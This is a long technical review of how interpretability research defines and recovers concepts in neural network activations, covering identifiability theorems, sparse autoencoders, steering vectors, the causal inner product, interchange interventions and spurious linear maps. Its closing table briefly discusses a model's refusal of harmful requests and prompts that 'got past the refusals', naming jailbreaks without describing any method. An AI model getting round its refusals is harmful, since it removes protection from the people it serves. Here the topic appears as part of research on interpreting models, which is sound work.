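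The most serious gap in this definition, which reconstruction error shares, is that a matching set of inputs is no evidence that the network uses the concept. A neuron could be active on all tigers and nothing else while all its outgoing weights were zero. It would have a perfect F1 score for "tiger" but no effect on any output. This definition also excludes steering vectors, because they don't pick out any inputs.

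## A concept as a hidden cause of the activations

None of the definitions so far settles whether the concepts a method finds are the only possible ones. PCA, non-negative matrix factorisation and k-means all rebuilt the three photographs of dogs and balls exactly, but with different concepts. A statistical definition treats a concept as an unobserved random variable, such as whether a text is French, and the activation vectors as the output of a process that mixes the concepts. Extracting concepts then means inverting this process. The main advantage is that one can prove, for stated assumptions about the concepts and the mixing, whether the activations have only one explanation.

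In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Chandler Squires and Pradeep Ravikumar describe such a process with two ingredients. The concept distribution *Q* gives the probability of each combination of concepts, **c**. The mixing kernel *K* gives the probability of each activation vector for a given combination. Together they determine how often each activation vector occurs:

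*P*(**a**) = Σ *K*(**a** | **c**) *Q*(**c**)

where the sum runs over all combinations. By Bayes' rule, they also determine what an activation vector reveals about the concepts:

*H*(**c** | **a**) = *K*(**a** | **c**) *Q*(**c**) / *P*(**a**)

Squires and Ravikumar call *H* the induced concept extractor. It returns probabilities because random mixing can leave the concept uncertain. The usual SAE assumptions are a special case, in which *Q* produces only sparse vectors and *K* multiplies them by a fixed matrix.

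Two models are feature equivalent ("feature" here means an activation) if they have the same *P*. A researcher sees only samples from *P*, so no amount of data can tell such models apart. In the paper's smallest example, a layer has two possible activation vectors, U and V. The first model has concepts A and B. A produces U two times in three and V otherwise, while B always produces V. The second model has concepts C and D. C always produces U, and D always produces V.

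| Model | Concept | Probability | Occurs together with U | Occurs together with V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3/4 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |
| First | B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Rival | C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rival | D | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In both models, U and V each occur half the time. But when V occurs, A and B are equally likely under the first model, while D is certain under the rival. The randomness comes partly from noise in the mixing in the first model, but entirely from variation in the concepts in the rival. Choosing between the models requires an assumption about the mixing.

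### When only one explanation remains

The paper's intersection theorem shows what such assumptions have to achieve. Suppose that somebody replaces the concepts **c** with a one-to-one re-encoding of them, τ(**c**). The activations cannot reveal the change if the new concepts still have a distribution that the assumptions allow, and if an allowed mixing turns them into the same activation vectors as before. Let *T*(𝒬) be the set of re-encodings that meet the first condition, *T*(𝒦) the set that meet the second, and *G* a group of changes that nobody minds, such as listing the concepts in a different order. Then

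if *T*(𝒬) ∩ *T*(𝒦) ⊆ *G*, any two allowed models with the same *P* differ only by a change in *G*.

The concepts are then identifiable up to *G*. An assumption about the concepts helps by removing re-encodings from the first set, and an assumption about the mixing helps by removing them from the second.

The theorem's conditions exclude the two-state example. Every allowed mixing must be a continuous one-to-one function followed by the same noise process, which must never turn two different distributions into the same one. Mixing without noise qualifies, as does mixing with Gaussian noise of a fixed covariance. Every allowed concept distribution must also cover the whole space of concepts.

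### Independent concepts and the rotation problem

It might seem enough to assume that the concepts vary independently and that the mixing is linear. The classic counterexample uses Gaussian concepts. In the earlier example, **a** = *c*(1, 0) + *u*(1, 1), let French *c* and formality *u* be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so that a negative value means less than average. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

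*c*′ = (*c* + *u*)/√2 and *u*′ = (*u* − *c*)/√2

which are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The same activation vector is now

**a** = *c*′(1.41, 0.71) + *u*′(0, 0.71)

The new concepts mean something like "French and formal" and "formal rather than French", and they explain the data as well as the original ones. A Gaussian distribution with mean 0 is determined by its covariance matrix, and both pairs of concepts give the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Rotating the concepts by any other angle would give the same matrix.

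Independent component analysis (ICA) removes the ambiguity by assuming that at most one concept is Gaussian. Suppose that *c* and *u* are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If they have the same sign, *c*′ is 1.41 or −1.41 and *u*′ is 0. If their signs differ, *c*′ is 0 and *u*′ is 1.41 or −1.41. The rotated variables are still uncorrelated but not independent, because exactly one of them is always zero. An algorithm that looks for independent variables can therefore reject them, while PCA cannot because it uses only covariances. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the concepts are non-Gaussian and have variance 1, only their order and signs remain undetermined.

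ICA requires concepts to be statistically independent. French and formality, for example, are not independent if many of the French texts are legal documents. In its classical form, ICA also allows no more concepts than the layer has dimensions, which rules out superposition. The mixing must be linear, because if it could be any nonlinear function, too many re-encodings of the concepts would satisfy independence.

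### Sparse concepts and the spark condition

Sparse dictionary learning, the theory closest to SAEs, replaces independence with the assumption that at most *s* concepts are active at once. There can then be more concepts than dimensions. Let the columns of *D* be the concepts' write vectors. The spark of *D* is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The condition for uniqueness is

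spark(*D*) > 2*s*

To see why, suppose two codes **c** and **c**′, each with at most *s* active concepts, gave the same activation vector. Then *D*(**c** − **c**′) = 0, and **c** − **c**′ has at most 2*s* non-zero entries. Any 2*s* columns of *D* are linearly independent, so **c** = **c**′.

This argument takes *D* as known. Squires and Ravikumar also use their theorem to rederive an older result, that the data determine *D* apart from the order and scale of its columns. An undetectable re-encoding must be linear and must turn every code with at most *s* active concepts into another such code. Only matrices that reorder and rescale the concepts do this.

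The photographs of dogs and balls show how the condition can fail. With the atoms (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "ball" and (0.71, 0.71) for "dog with ball", any two are linearly independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. The activation vector (2, 2) must mean "dog with ball" if only one concept can be active at a time, but it could also mean "dog" and "ball" if two can be active. If a composite concept's write vector is a weighted sum of two others, the spark is at most 3, however many dimensions the layer has.

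The theorem also requires every combination of up to *s* concepts to have some chance of occurring. Concepts that exclude each other, such as past and present tense in a short sentence, violate this assumption.

Computing the spark of a large matrix is impractical, so researchers usually use the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms. A standard bound is spark(*D*) ≥ 1 + 1/μ. With μ = 0.1, this guarantees a unique code for up to five active concepts, and with μ = 0.5, for only one. Barez and colleagues consider high coherence probably unavoidable in language models. They describe attempts to fine-tune a model together with its SAE to make the atoms closer to orthogonal. This brings the assumption closer to true, but it changes the network, so the resulting concepts may not be those of the original.

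Even when the data determine the concepts, an SAE may not find them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that SAEs generally fail to recover the true concepts unless the concepts are extremely sparse, in effect active one at a time. In one example, three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest concept looks like the strongest. But both sets of strengths give the same activation vector, so no method could tell them apart from that vector alone. The example therefore shows a loss of information in the layer more than a defect of SAEs. By contrast, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a particular SAE training algorithm recovers all the true concepts under the paper's own statistical model.

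### Recovering only the concepts of interest

Causal representation learning tries to recover every hidden variable, which typically takes an intervention on each. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues aim to recover less. They assume only that some hidden vector **h** produces the input through an unknown one-to-one, differentiable function, and the entries of **h** need not be true causes or mean anything to people. A simple concept, such as redness, is a read vector **w**, and the concept's value is **w** · **h**. A concept with several parts uses several read vectors.

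They replace interventions with selected datasets. Suppose that somebody collects images with a target redness *b* but judges redness with a Gaussian error of variance σ². The selected images then have the concept-conditional distribution

*p*ᵦ(**h**) ∝ *p*(**h**) exp(−(*b* − **w** · **h**)² / 2σ²)

where *p* is the distribution of all the images. Dividing by *p* and taking logarithms gives

log [*p*ᵦ(**h**) / *p*(**h**)] = −(*b* − **w** · **h**)² / 2σ² + constant

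The unknown distribution *p* cancels, so the ratio depends only on how red an image is. A classifier trained to tell the selected images from the rest estimates this ratio. Even if roses are more common among the red images, they don't distort it.

One selected set is not enough to recover the redness, because an image slightly redder than the target has the same ratio as one less red by the same amount. Subtracting the log ratio for a target *b*₂ from the log ratio for a target *b*₁ leaves (*b*₁ − *b*₂)(**w** · **h**)/σ² plus a constant, which is the redness up to scale and shift.

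So one concept needs three datasets, the unselected one and two selected ones. Typically, *n* + 2 datasets are enough for *n* simple concepts, however many dimensions **h** has. For five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions, that is seven datasets, whereas Rajendran and colleagues say the causal approach would need 1,000 or more. The read vectors must be linearly independent, and for any two concepts, some dataset must select on the first but not the second. In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, the learned values explained 94 to 99 per cent of the variance in the true values.

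People must choose the concepts and select the data, so the method resembles a probe more than an SAE. The selection must also depend only on the chosen concepts. Otherwise, the method has the same problem as the difference of means, which mixes French with legal language when the French texts are mostly legal documents.

### What next-token prediction determines

Language models are not trained to invert a mixing process, but predicting the next word may push them towards doing so. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts with a limited number of values, such as tense or topic, generate both a text and its next token. They then compare the correct next-token probabilities with the formula that a language model uses to compute them, and derive that the model's final activation vector is approximately

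**a**(*x*) ≈ *M* **ℓ**(*x*) + **b**

where *M* is a fixed matrix, **b** is a constant and **ℓ**(*x*) lists the log probability of every combination of concept values given the text *x*. The approximation requires that the text nearly determines the concepts and that certain tokens differ little in what they imply about them.

A vector in this formula encodes how probable a concept is given the text, not how strongly the concept is present. For example, when the probability that a text is in French rises from 99 to 99.99 per cent, the log probability that it is in English falls from −4.6 to −9.2, although the text may be equally French in both cases.

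The formula also doesn't isolate single concepts. With 27 yes/no concepts, **ℓ**(*x*) has 2²⁷ entries, about 134 million, which is too many to recover from a vector with a few thousand entries. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, derives a version with a separate log probability for each value of each concept, which needs only 54 entries for the same 27 concepts. The group acknowledges that many solutions still fit and adds a sparsity assumption to narrow them down. The theorem gives a reason to expect linear mixing, but separating the concepts takes further assumptions, like those of dictionary learning.

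In the 2025 paper, the group tested the theory on 27 yes/no concepts, using pairs of texts that differed in only one concept. For each concept, they computed a difference vector and trained a probe. As the theory predicts, each probe's weights aligned with its own concept's difference vector and much less with the others. They also looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe's output. The average correlation, where 1 would be perfect recovery, stayed below 0.8 for all four kinds of SAE.

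A layer's size can also affect whether it mixes the hidden variables linearly. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study classifiers whose labels depend on *n*′ separate linear combinations of the hidden variables. They prove that if the layer has at least *n*′ dimensions, the part of the best representation that affects the labels is linear in those variables. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In experiments with *n*′ = 8, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones only when the layer had fewer than eight dimensions. The hidden variables can still outnumber the dimensions, and one can recover them individually if they are sparse and the spark condition holds. But if a layer has fewer than *n*′ dimensions, the linear mixing that dictionary methods assume may be absent.

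Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested methods on about 382,000 sentences generated from a grammar, with voice, tense, sentiment and subject area as the known hidden variables. They trained SAEs on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The codes contained nearly all the information about each concept, and most latents responded to only one concept. But a probe generally needed about ten latents to reach its best accuracy on a concept. The SAEs had therefore recovered the concepts up to a linear map, but had not isolated each one in a single latent.

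Correlated concepts are harder to identify. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) trains autoencoders on the differences between the activation vectors of paired inputs. It proves that these differences can determine the changes in the concepts up to order and scale, even when the concepts are statistically dependent. As the theory predicted, this method handled correlation better than probes in tests by Mueller and colleagues. Its overall recovery of the concepts stayed steady as they raised the correlation between two concepts in the training data to 1, while that of probes deteriorated once the correlation passed 0.5.

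*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) also proves that concepts can be recovered up to order and scale, assuming that they map linearly to activations. When concepts outnumber dimensions, it relies on the sparsity results.

### Ideal conditions and real networks

Most of these theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training, and a small departure from those assumptions can have a large effect. It was already known that if two models give exactly the same output probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map converts one model's representations into the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same, however small the Kullback–Leibler divergence between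 them, which is closely related to the usual training loss.

Nielsen and colleagues construct a model with output vectors so long that it is almost certain of one answer for each input. They then rearrange the clusters of activation vectors together with the matching output vectors. The predictions barely change, but no linear map relates the old arrangement to the new one. They observed something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, some of which performed about equally well but had quite different representations. A low training loss alone is therefore weak evidence that a theorem about perfect training applies. They also define a stricter measure of closeness that does guarantee similar representations, and in experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure.

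Extraction can also fall short. On artificial data that met the spark condition, Zhou and Klindt recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly when the method had examples of their true values. Without such examples, dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time, and clearly less when more were active.

With real text or images, nobody knows the true hidden variables, or whether a single correct set exists. Zhou and Klindt call the existence of a true sparse process "perhaps a philosophical question". Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar, but this avoids only part of the problem, because the two language models had learned from ordinary text and not from the grammar. If the real process violates the theorem's assumptions, a method still returns concepts, but the theorem no longer applies to them. Squires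 and Ravikumar list this case as an open problem.

One response is to require a unique solution without requiring that it match the true process behind the activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. Researchers can check this on real networks, where separate runs of ordinary SAEs often disagree. But agreement between runs is a much weaker requirement than recovering a cause. For example, PCA normally returns the same directions every time, including "dog rather than ball", and simply listing the neurons also gives the same result every time.

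Recovering a hidden cause is not evidence that the network uses it, just as finding a matching set of inputs is not. Zhou and Klindt's theorem helps only slightly. It shows that training forces the variables that matter for the labels into the representation, but any spare dimensions can contain other variables. Recovering a concept also doesn't guarantee that it can be changed separately from others. When Mueller and colleagues changed the latent that best matched one concept, other concepts often changed too.

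## A concept as a variable that interventions can change

An interventional definition requires that the network use the concept. A direction encodes "written in French" only if moving the activation vector along it changes the network's output as changing the language of the text would. If the next word should be "king", the change should make "roi" more likely, but not "queen".

Steering vectors fit this definition directly, but a probe does so only once it has been turned into a method for altering the activations. The definition also needs a standard for what changing the concept would do, which researchers have taken from word pairs, sentence pairs and small algorithms.

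### Concepts defined by pairs of words

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) treats a concept as a factor of variation that one can change in isolation. Formally, a concept is a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. The paper specifies a two-valued concept by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" for male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without changing the other. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not.

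A language model computes the probability of the next word *y* from its final activation vector **a** and a fixed output vector **g**(*y*) for each word in its vocabulary:

*P*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(**a**(*x*) · **g**(*y*))

Park and colleagues use this formula to separate three senses in which a concept can be "linear":

- Subspace: the differences **g**(queen) − **g**(king), **g**(woman) − **g**(man) and so on all point in the same direction, **w**.
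- Measurement: a linear probe on the activation vector gives the log odds of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector **s** to the activation vector changes this concept and no causally separable one.

The subspace sense implies the measurement sense. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels everything the two have in common, which leaves

log [*P*(queen) / *P*(king)] = **a** · (**g**(queen) − **g**(king)) = α **a** · **w**

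where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The shared direction **w** is therefore a read vector. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained gender probe could use the language as a clue, but **w** would not include it, because the two words in each pair are in the same language.

By the same algebra, adding α**s** changes the log odds of a pair by α **s** · **w**. To represent a concept in the intervention sense, **s** must therefore have a positive dot product with that concept's read vector and a dot product of zero with the read vector of every causally separable concept.

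### The causal inner product

Prompts that differ only in how probable they make one concept are hard to find, so Park and colleagues derive **s** from **w**. This requires knowing which directions are unrelated. Ordinary angles are not enough to determine this because, as in the residual stream, an invertible change of coordinates can change the angles between concepts without changing the network's output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

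Park and colleagues therefore look for a causal inner product, one that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. They use

⟨**w**, **w**′⟩ = **w**ᵀ Cov(**g**)⁻¹ **w**′

where Cov(**g**) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with every word in the vocabulary counted once. The justification is that learning that a randomly drawn word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The write vector is then

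**s** = Cov(**g**)⁻¹ **w**

This conversion between read and write vectors uses the covariance of the output vectors, while the earlier one used the covariance of the activations. The assumption also leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing them.

For a small case, take a vocabulary of four words with the output vectors

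king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1), reine (2, 1)

Both gender pairs differ by (1, 0), and both language pairs differ by (1, 1). These directions have an ordinary dot product of 1 and are 45 degrees apart. The covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the inverse by (1, 1) gives (0, 4), whose dot product with (1, 0) is zero, so gender and language are orthogonal under the causal inner product.

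Multiplying the inverse by (1, 0) gives (4, −4), so the write vector for gender points along (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the activation vector raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. Adding the read vector (1, 0) would raise both log odds by 1, making the output more French as well as more female.

### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Twenty-two came from a standard collection of word analogies, such as verb forms, plurals and capital cities. Four were pairs of languages, and the last contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the held-out pair aligned with it. For every concept except thing⇒part, the real pairs aligned much better than 100,000 random pairs did.

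Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts, were less close to orthogonal. The French⇒Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male⇒female direction did not. In the steering test, adding the write vector for male⇒female raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". After the prompt "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of the vector made "queen" the most likely next word.

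The orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that it appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles anyway. The steering test mostly measures the same geometry of output vectors again, because Park and colleagues changed only the final activation vector. Adding **s** to that vector shifts the log odds of any two words by **s** · (**g**(*y*) − **g**(*y*′)), whatever the prompt. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address earlier layers, where a change has to pass through the rest of the network.

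### Concepts without word pairs

Many concepts have no one-word opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the definition to concepts such as "is an animal". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that counterfactual pairs do not naturally cover the Golden Gate Bridge, a concept for which researchers have found an SAE latent.

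In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) drop the word pairs. They point out that no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Word pairs are also ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" could differ in gender, first letter or playing card. Nguyen and Leng define a concept as a vector of length 1 in an idealised space, which a fixed map connects to the activations. To estimate it, they take pairs of contrasting prompts, subtract the activation vectors in each pair, divide each difference by its length and add up the results. This is the maximum likelihood estimate if the directions of the differences scatter symmetrically around the true one.

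In the simplest version, the map leaves the activations unchanged, and the method is a difference of means, except that each pair's difference is rescaled to the same length so that every pair counts equally. For example, if two pairs give the differences (10, 0) and (0, 1), the ordinary average points along (10, 1), but the sum of the rescaled differences points along (1, 1).

Nguyen and Leng still define a "binary concept" and derive each direction from a two-way contrast, although they present the framework as going beyond binary concepts. They extend the method to whole prompts and to any layer, but lose the requirement that only one thing varies, so the estimate can mix concepts, as any difference of means can.

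### Swapping one direction between two sentences

On the Alignment Forum, Fabien, writing for the organisation SaferAI, proposed a test that uses pairs of sentences. By this definition, a direction **d** of length 1 encodes a concept if the part of the activation vector along **d** contains only information about the concept and the rest contains only unrelated information. The test uses activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. One sentence might be "but her favorite color is" and the other the same with "his". The patched vector for the second sentence is

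**a**′ = **a**(his) + [**d** · **a**(her) − **d** · **a**(his)] **d**

If **d** encodes gender, the network should now continue as though the input had contained "her". The success rate compares the probability of a word such as "pink" in the patched run with its probability in the two unpatched runs. It is 1 if the probability matches that of the "her" run and 0 if patching has not changed it.

In the language model GPT-J, the directions of trained gender probes failed this test. RLACE, which looks for a direction whose removal stops linear classifiers from separating the classes, did fairly well. After training on English sentences, it even worked to some extent on French ones. The probes may have failed partly because **d** has to serve as both read and write vector. In the earlier example with French and formality, one more unit of French moves the activation vector by (1, 0). If two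 texts are equally formal and differ by one unit of French, a swap along (1, 0) reproduces this movement exactly, but a swap along the correct read vector (1, −1) moves the activations by (0.5, −0.5).

The test penalises a direction for missing information about the concept, but not for including other information. A direction that contained all the network's information about the sentence would score 100 per cent. Fabien therefore also measured the effect of each direction on unrelated concepts.

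Fabien then used gradient descent to find the direction that made the swap work best. This method worked slightly better than RLACE, but Fabien later became less confident in it. It did much worse on ordinary web text with the names and pronouns swapped, and removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks.

### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction takes its standard from an algorithm. The researcher writes down a few named variables and the rules that connect them, then asks whether the network reacts to changes as the algorithm does. The basic test is an interchange intervention:

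1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source, and run both the algorithm and the network on each.
2. In the algorithm's run on the base, replace one variable with its value from the source, and work out the new answer.
3. In the network's run on the base, replace the part of the activation vector that supposedly encodes this variable with the same part from the source.
4. Let the network finish, and check whether its answer matches the algorithm's.

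Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the answers match.

Suppose the task is to look at four letters and say whether the first two and the last two stand in the same relation. The answer for A A B B is "yes", because both pairs match, and so is the answer for A B C D, because neither does. The algorithm has two variables, *v*₁ for whether the first pair matches and *v*₂ for whether the second does, and answers "yes" if they are equal. Suppose also that a layer with two neurons represents them as

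**a** = *v*₁(0.6, 0.8) + *v*₂(−0.8, 0.6)

and that the later layers recover both values and compare them, treating anything above 0.5 as a match.

Suppose the base input is A B C C, with *v*₁ = 0 and *v*₂ = 1, and the source input is D D E F, with *v*₁ = 1 and *v*₂ = 0. The correct answer for both inputs is "no". If *v*₁ comes from the source and *v*₂ from the base, both variables are 1, so the algorithm's answer becomes "yes".

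The base has the activation vector (−0.8, 0.6) and the source has (0.6, 0.8). Their dot products with the two directions are (0, 1) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. Copying the first number from source to base gives (1, 1), and converting back to neuron activations gives (−0.2, 1.4). This vector encodes two matches, so the later layers output "yes", as the algorithm does.

Swapping the first neuron instead would give (0.6, 0.6). Its dot products with the two directions are 0.84 and −0.12, so the network would answer "no". The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network does not use *v*₁, when they had only chosen the wrong axes.

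### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the right axes, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. It starts with a random rotation of the activation space and carries out many interchange interventions on one or more of the rotated coordinates. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network more likely to give the algorithm's answers, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher has to choose how many coordinates to swap, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a variant that learns this number too.

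*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments for two variables, whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another. Further analysis showed that the subspace for entailment could be split into representations of the individual words, while the subspace for equality could not be split into representations of the individual objects. A perfect score can therefore come from swapping the information used to compute a variable rather than the variable itself.

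*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction adds the missing requirement that each variable have its own block of coordinates, separate from the others.

DAS needs a complete algorithm in advance, whereas *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, starts from groups of outputs. In one example, a language model predicts from short biographies whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It outputs "yes" for lawyers and "no" for painters, and for accountants it is more likely to output "yes" if they are men. A hidden variable is a causal differentiating concept between two groups if swapping it can move an input from one group to the other and swapping any other single variable cannot. If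 every hidden variable is such a concept for some pair of groups, and the groups depend log-linearly on the variables, the variables are identifiable up to order and scale. On artificial data with two linearly mixed variables, the recovered variables had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder without the constraint.

### If the map can be arbitrarily nonlinear

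A rotation is only one way of converting activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible function is allowed. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always give different activation vectors, in every layer.
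- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A simplified construction shows why this is possible. The map converts each activation vector into two parts, the value of the variable and a code that identifies the input. A swap keeps the base input's code and replaces its value with the source input's value. If the two values differ, no natural input has this combination, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation vector, including one that produces the algorithm's answer. The swap then gives the right answer because of how the map was chosen, so the result is not evidence about how the network computes its answer.

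Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps in practice. With linear maps, a small network trained on a numerical version of the four-letter task seemed to lose the two equality variables by its third layer. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all layers, and even an untrained network with random weights reached more than 80 per cent. Accuracy for one algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear maps lacked the capacity for this algorithm.

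Another test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. An eight-layer nonlinear map aligned the algorithm with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before training began. It also aligned the algorithm with two smaller Pythia models that never learned the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only late in the large model's training, roughly when the model learned the task.

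Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that the concepts are linear, but without a restriction, passing the test tells us little about the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already shown that several algorithms can match the same network. The theorem goes further by showing that the match doesn't depend on how the network works.

### Replies that restrict the map

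Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any object carries out almost any computation if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. Geiger and colleagues would say that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map, because the map lets someone control the output, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation.

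They argue that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child judges relations between shapes and between faces by the four-letter algorithm, the same algorithm should work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this reply. Their nonlinear map worked on held-out sentences with familiar names but failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

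This makes generalisation a better criterion than linearity alone, but researchers still have to decide how different the new inputs should be. A similar dispute arose over probes, because a complex classifier may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Sutter and colleagues note that probing researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Running the same search on an untrained network at least gives a baseline, though that baseline can be high, as it was for their randomly initialised Pythia models.

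### Spurious matches with linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions is also not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output. In terms of virtual neurons, the map can combine one concept's read vector with another concept's write vector.

One thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male (−1) or female (+1). The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, so the model's behaviour stays the same. In a simplified version, the activation vector contains only this neuron and a second number, which makes the next verb plural if it is positive and singular if it is negative. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5). An invertible linear map can use (1, 0) as its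 read vector for gender and (1, 1) as the matching write vector. Replacing the gender reading for "the man" with the one for "the woman" then adds 2 × (1, 1) to the activation vector. The result is (1, 1.5), which makes the verb plural. This suggests that gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

Allowing only rotations would exclude this map, because a rotation uses the same vector to read and to write. But it would also exclude the correct map for any concept whose read and write vectors differ. Sutter and colleagues prove that a spurious linear map exists whenever one direction cleanly separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the spread within each class is small enough relative to the distance from the steering threshold. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

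They found such maps in real models by applying a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they made the gender of the subject appear to control the number of the verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, they studied the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which researchers had considered a plausible variable. For example, 27 + 64 is 91 with a carry, and swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should give 81. The learned map produced the expected answers much more reliably than a rotation did. Yet removing its two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1.

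The small drop is good evidence that addition does not depend on these two dimensions, though models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The model could still store a carry variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also moved activations around the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the spurious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

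Swapping can also mislead if it creates activation vectors that the network never produces by itself, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. The swapped vector (−0.2, 1.4) in the four-letter example doesn't have this problem because the input A A B B produces it. If no input produces the swapped vector, the output may reflect how the network handles unfamiliar activations rather than how it uses the concept.

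### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, in which claims on each rung require stronger evidence than those on the rung below. They illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer computes or represents refusal |
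| Interventional | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the refusals, what change would have caused a refusal? | That change would have worked in this run | Whether it would work for other prompts |

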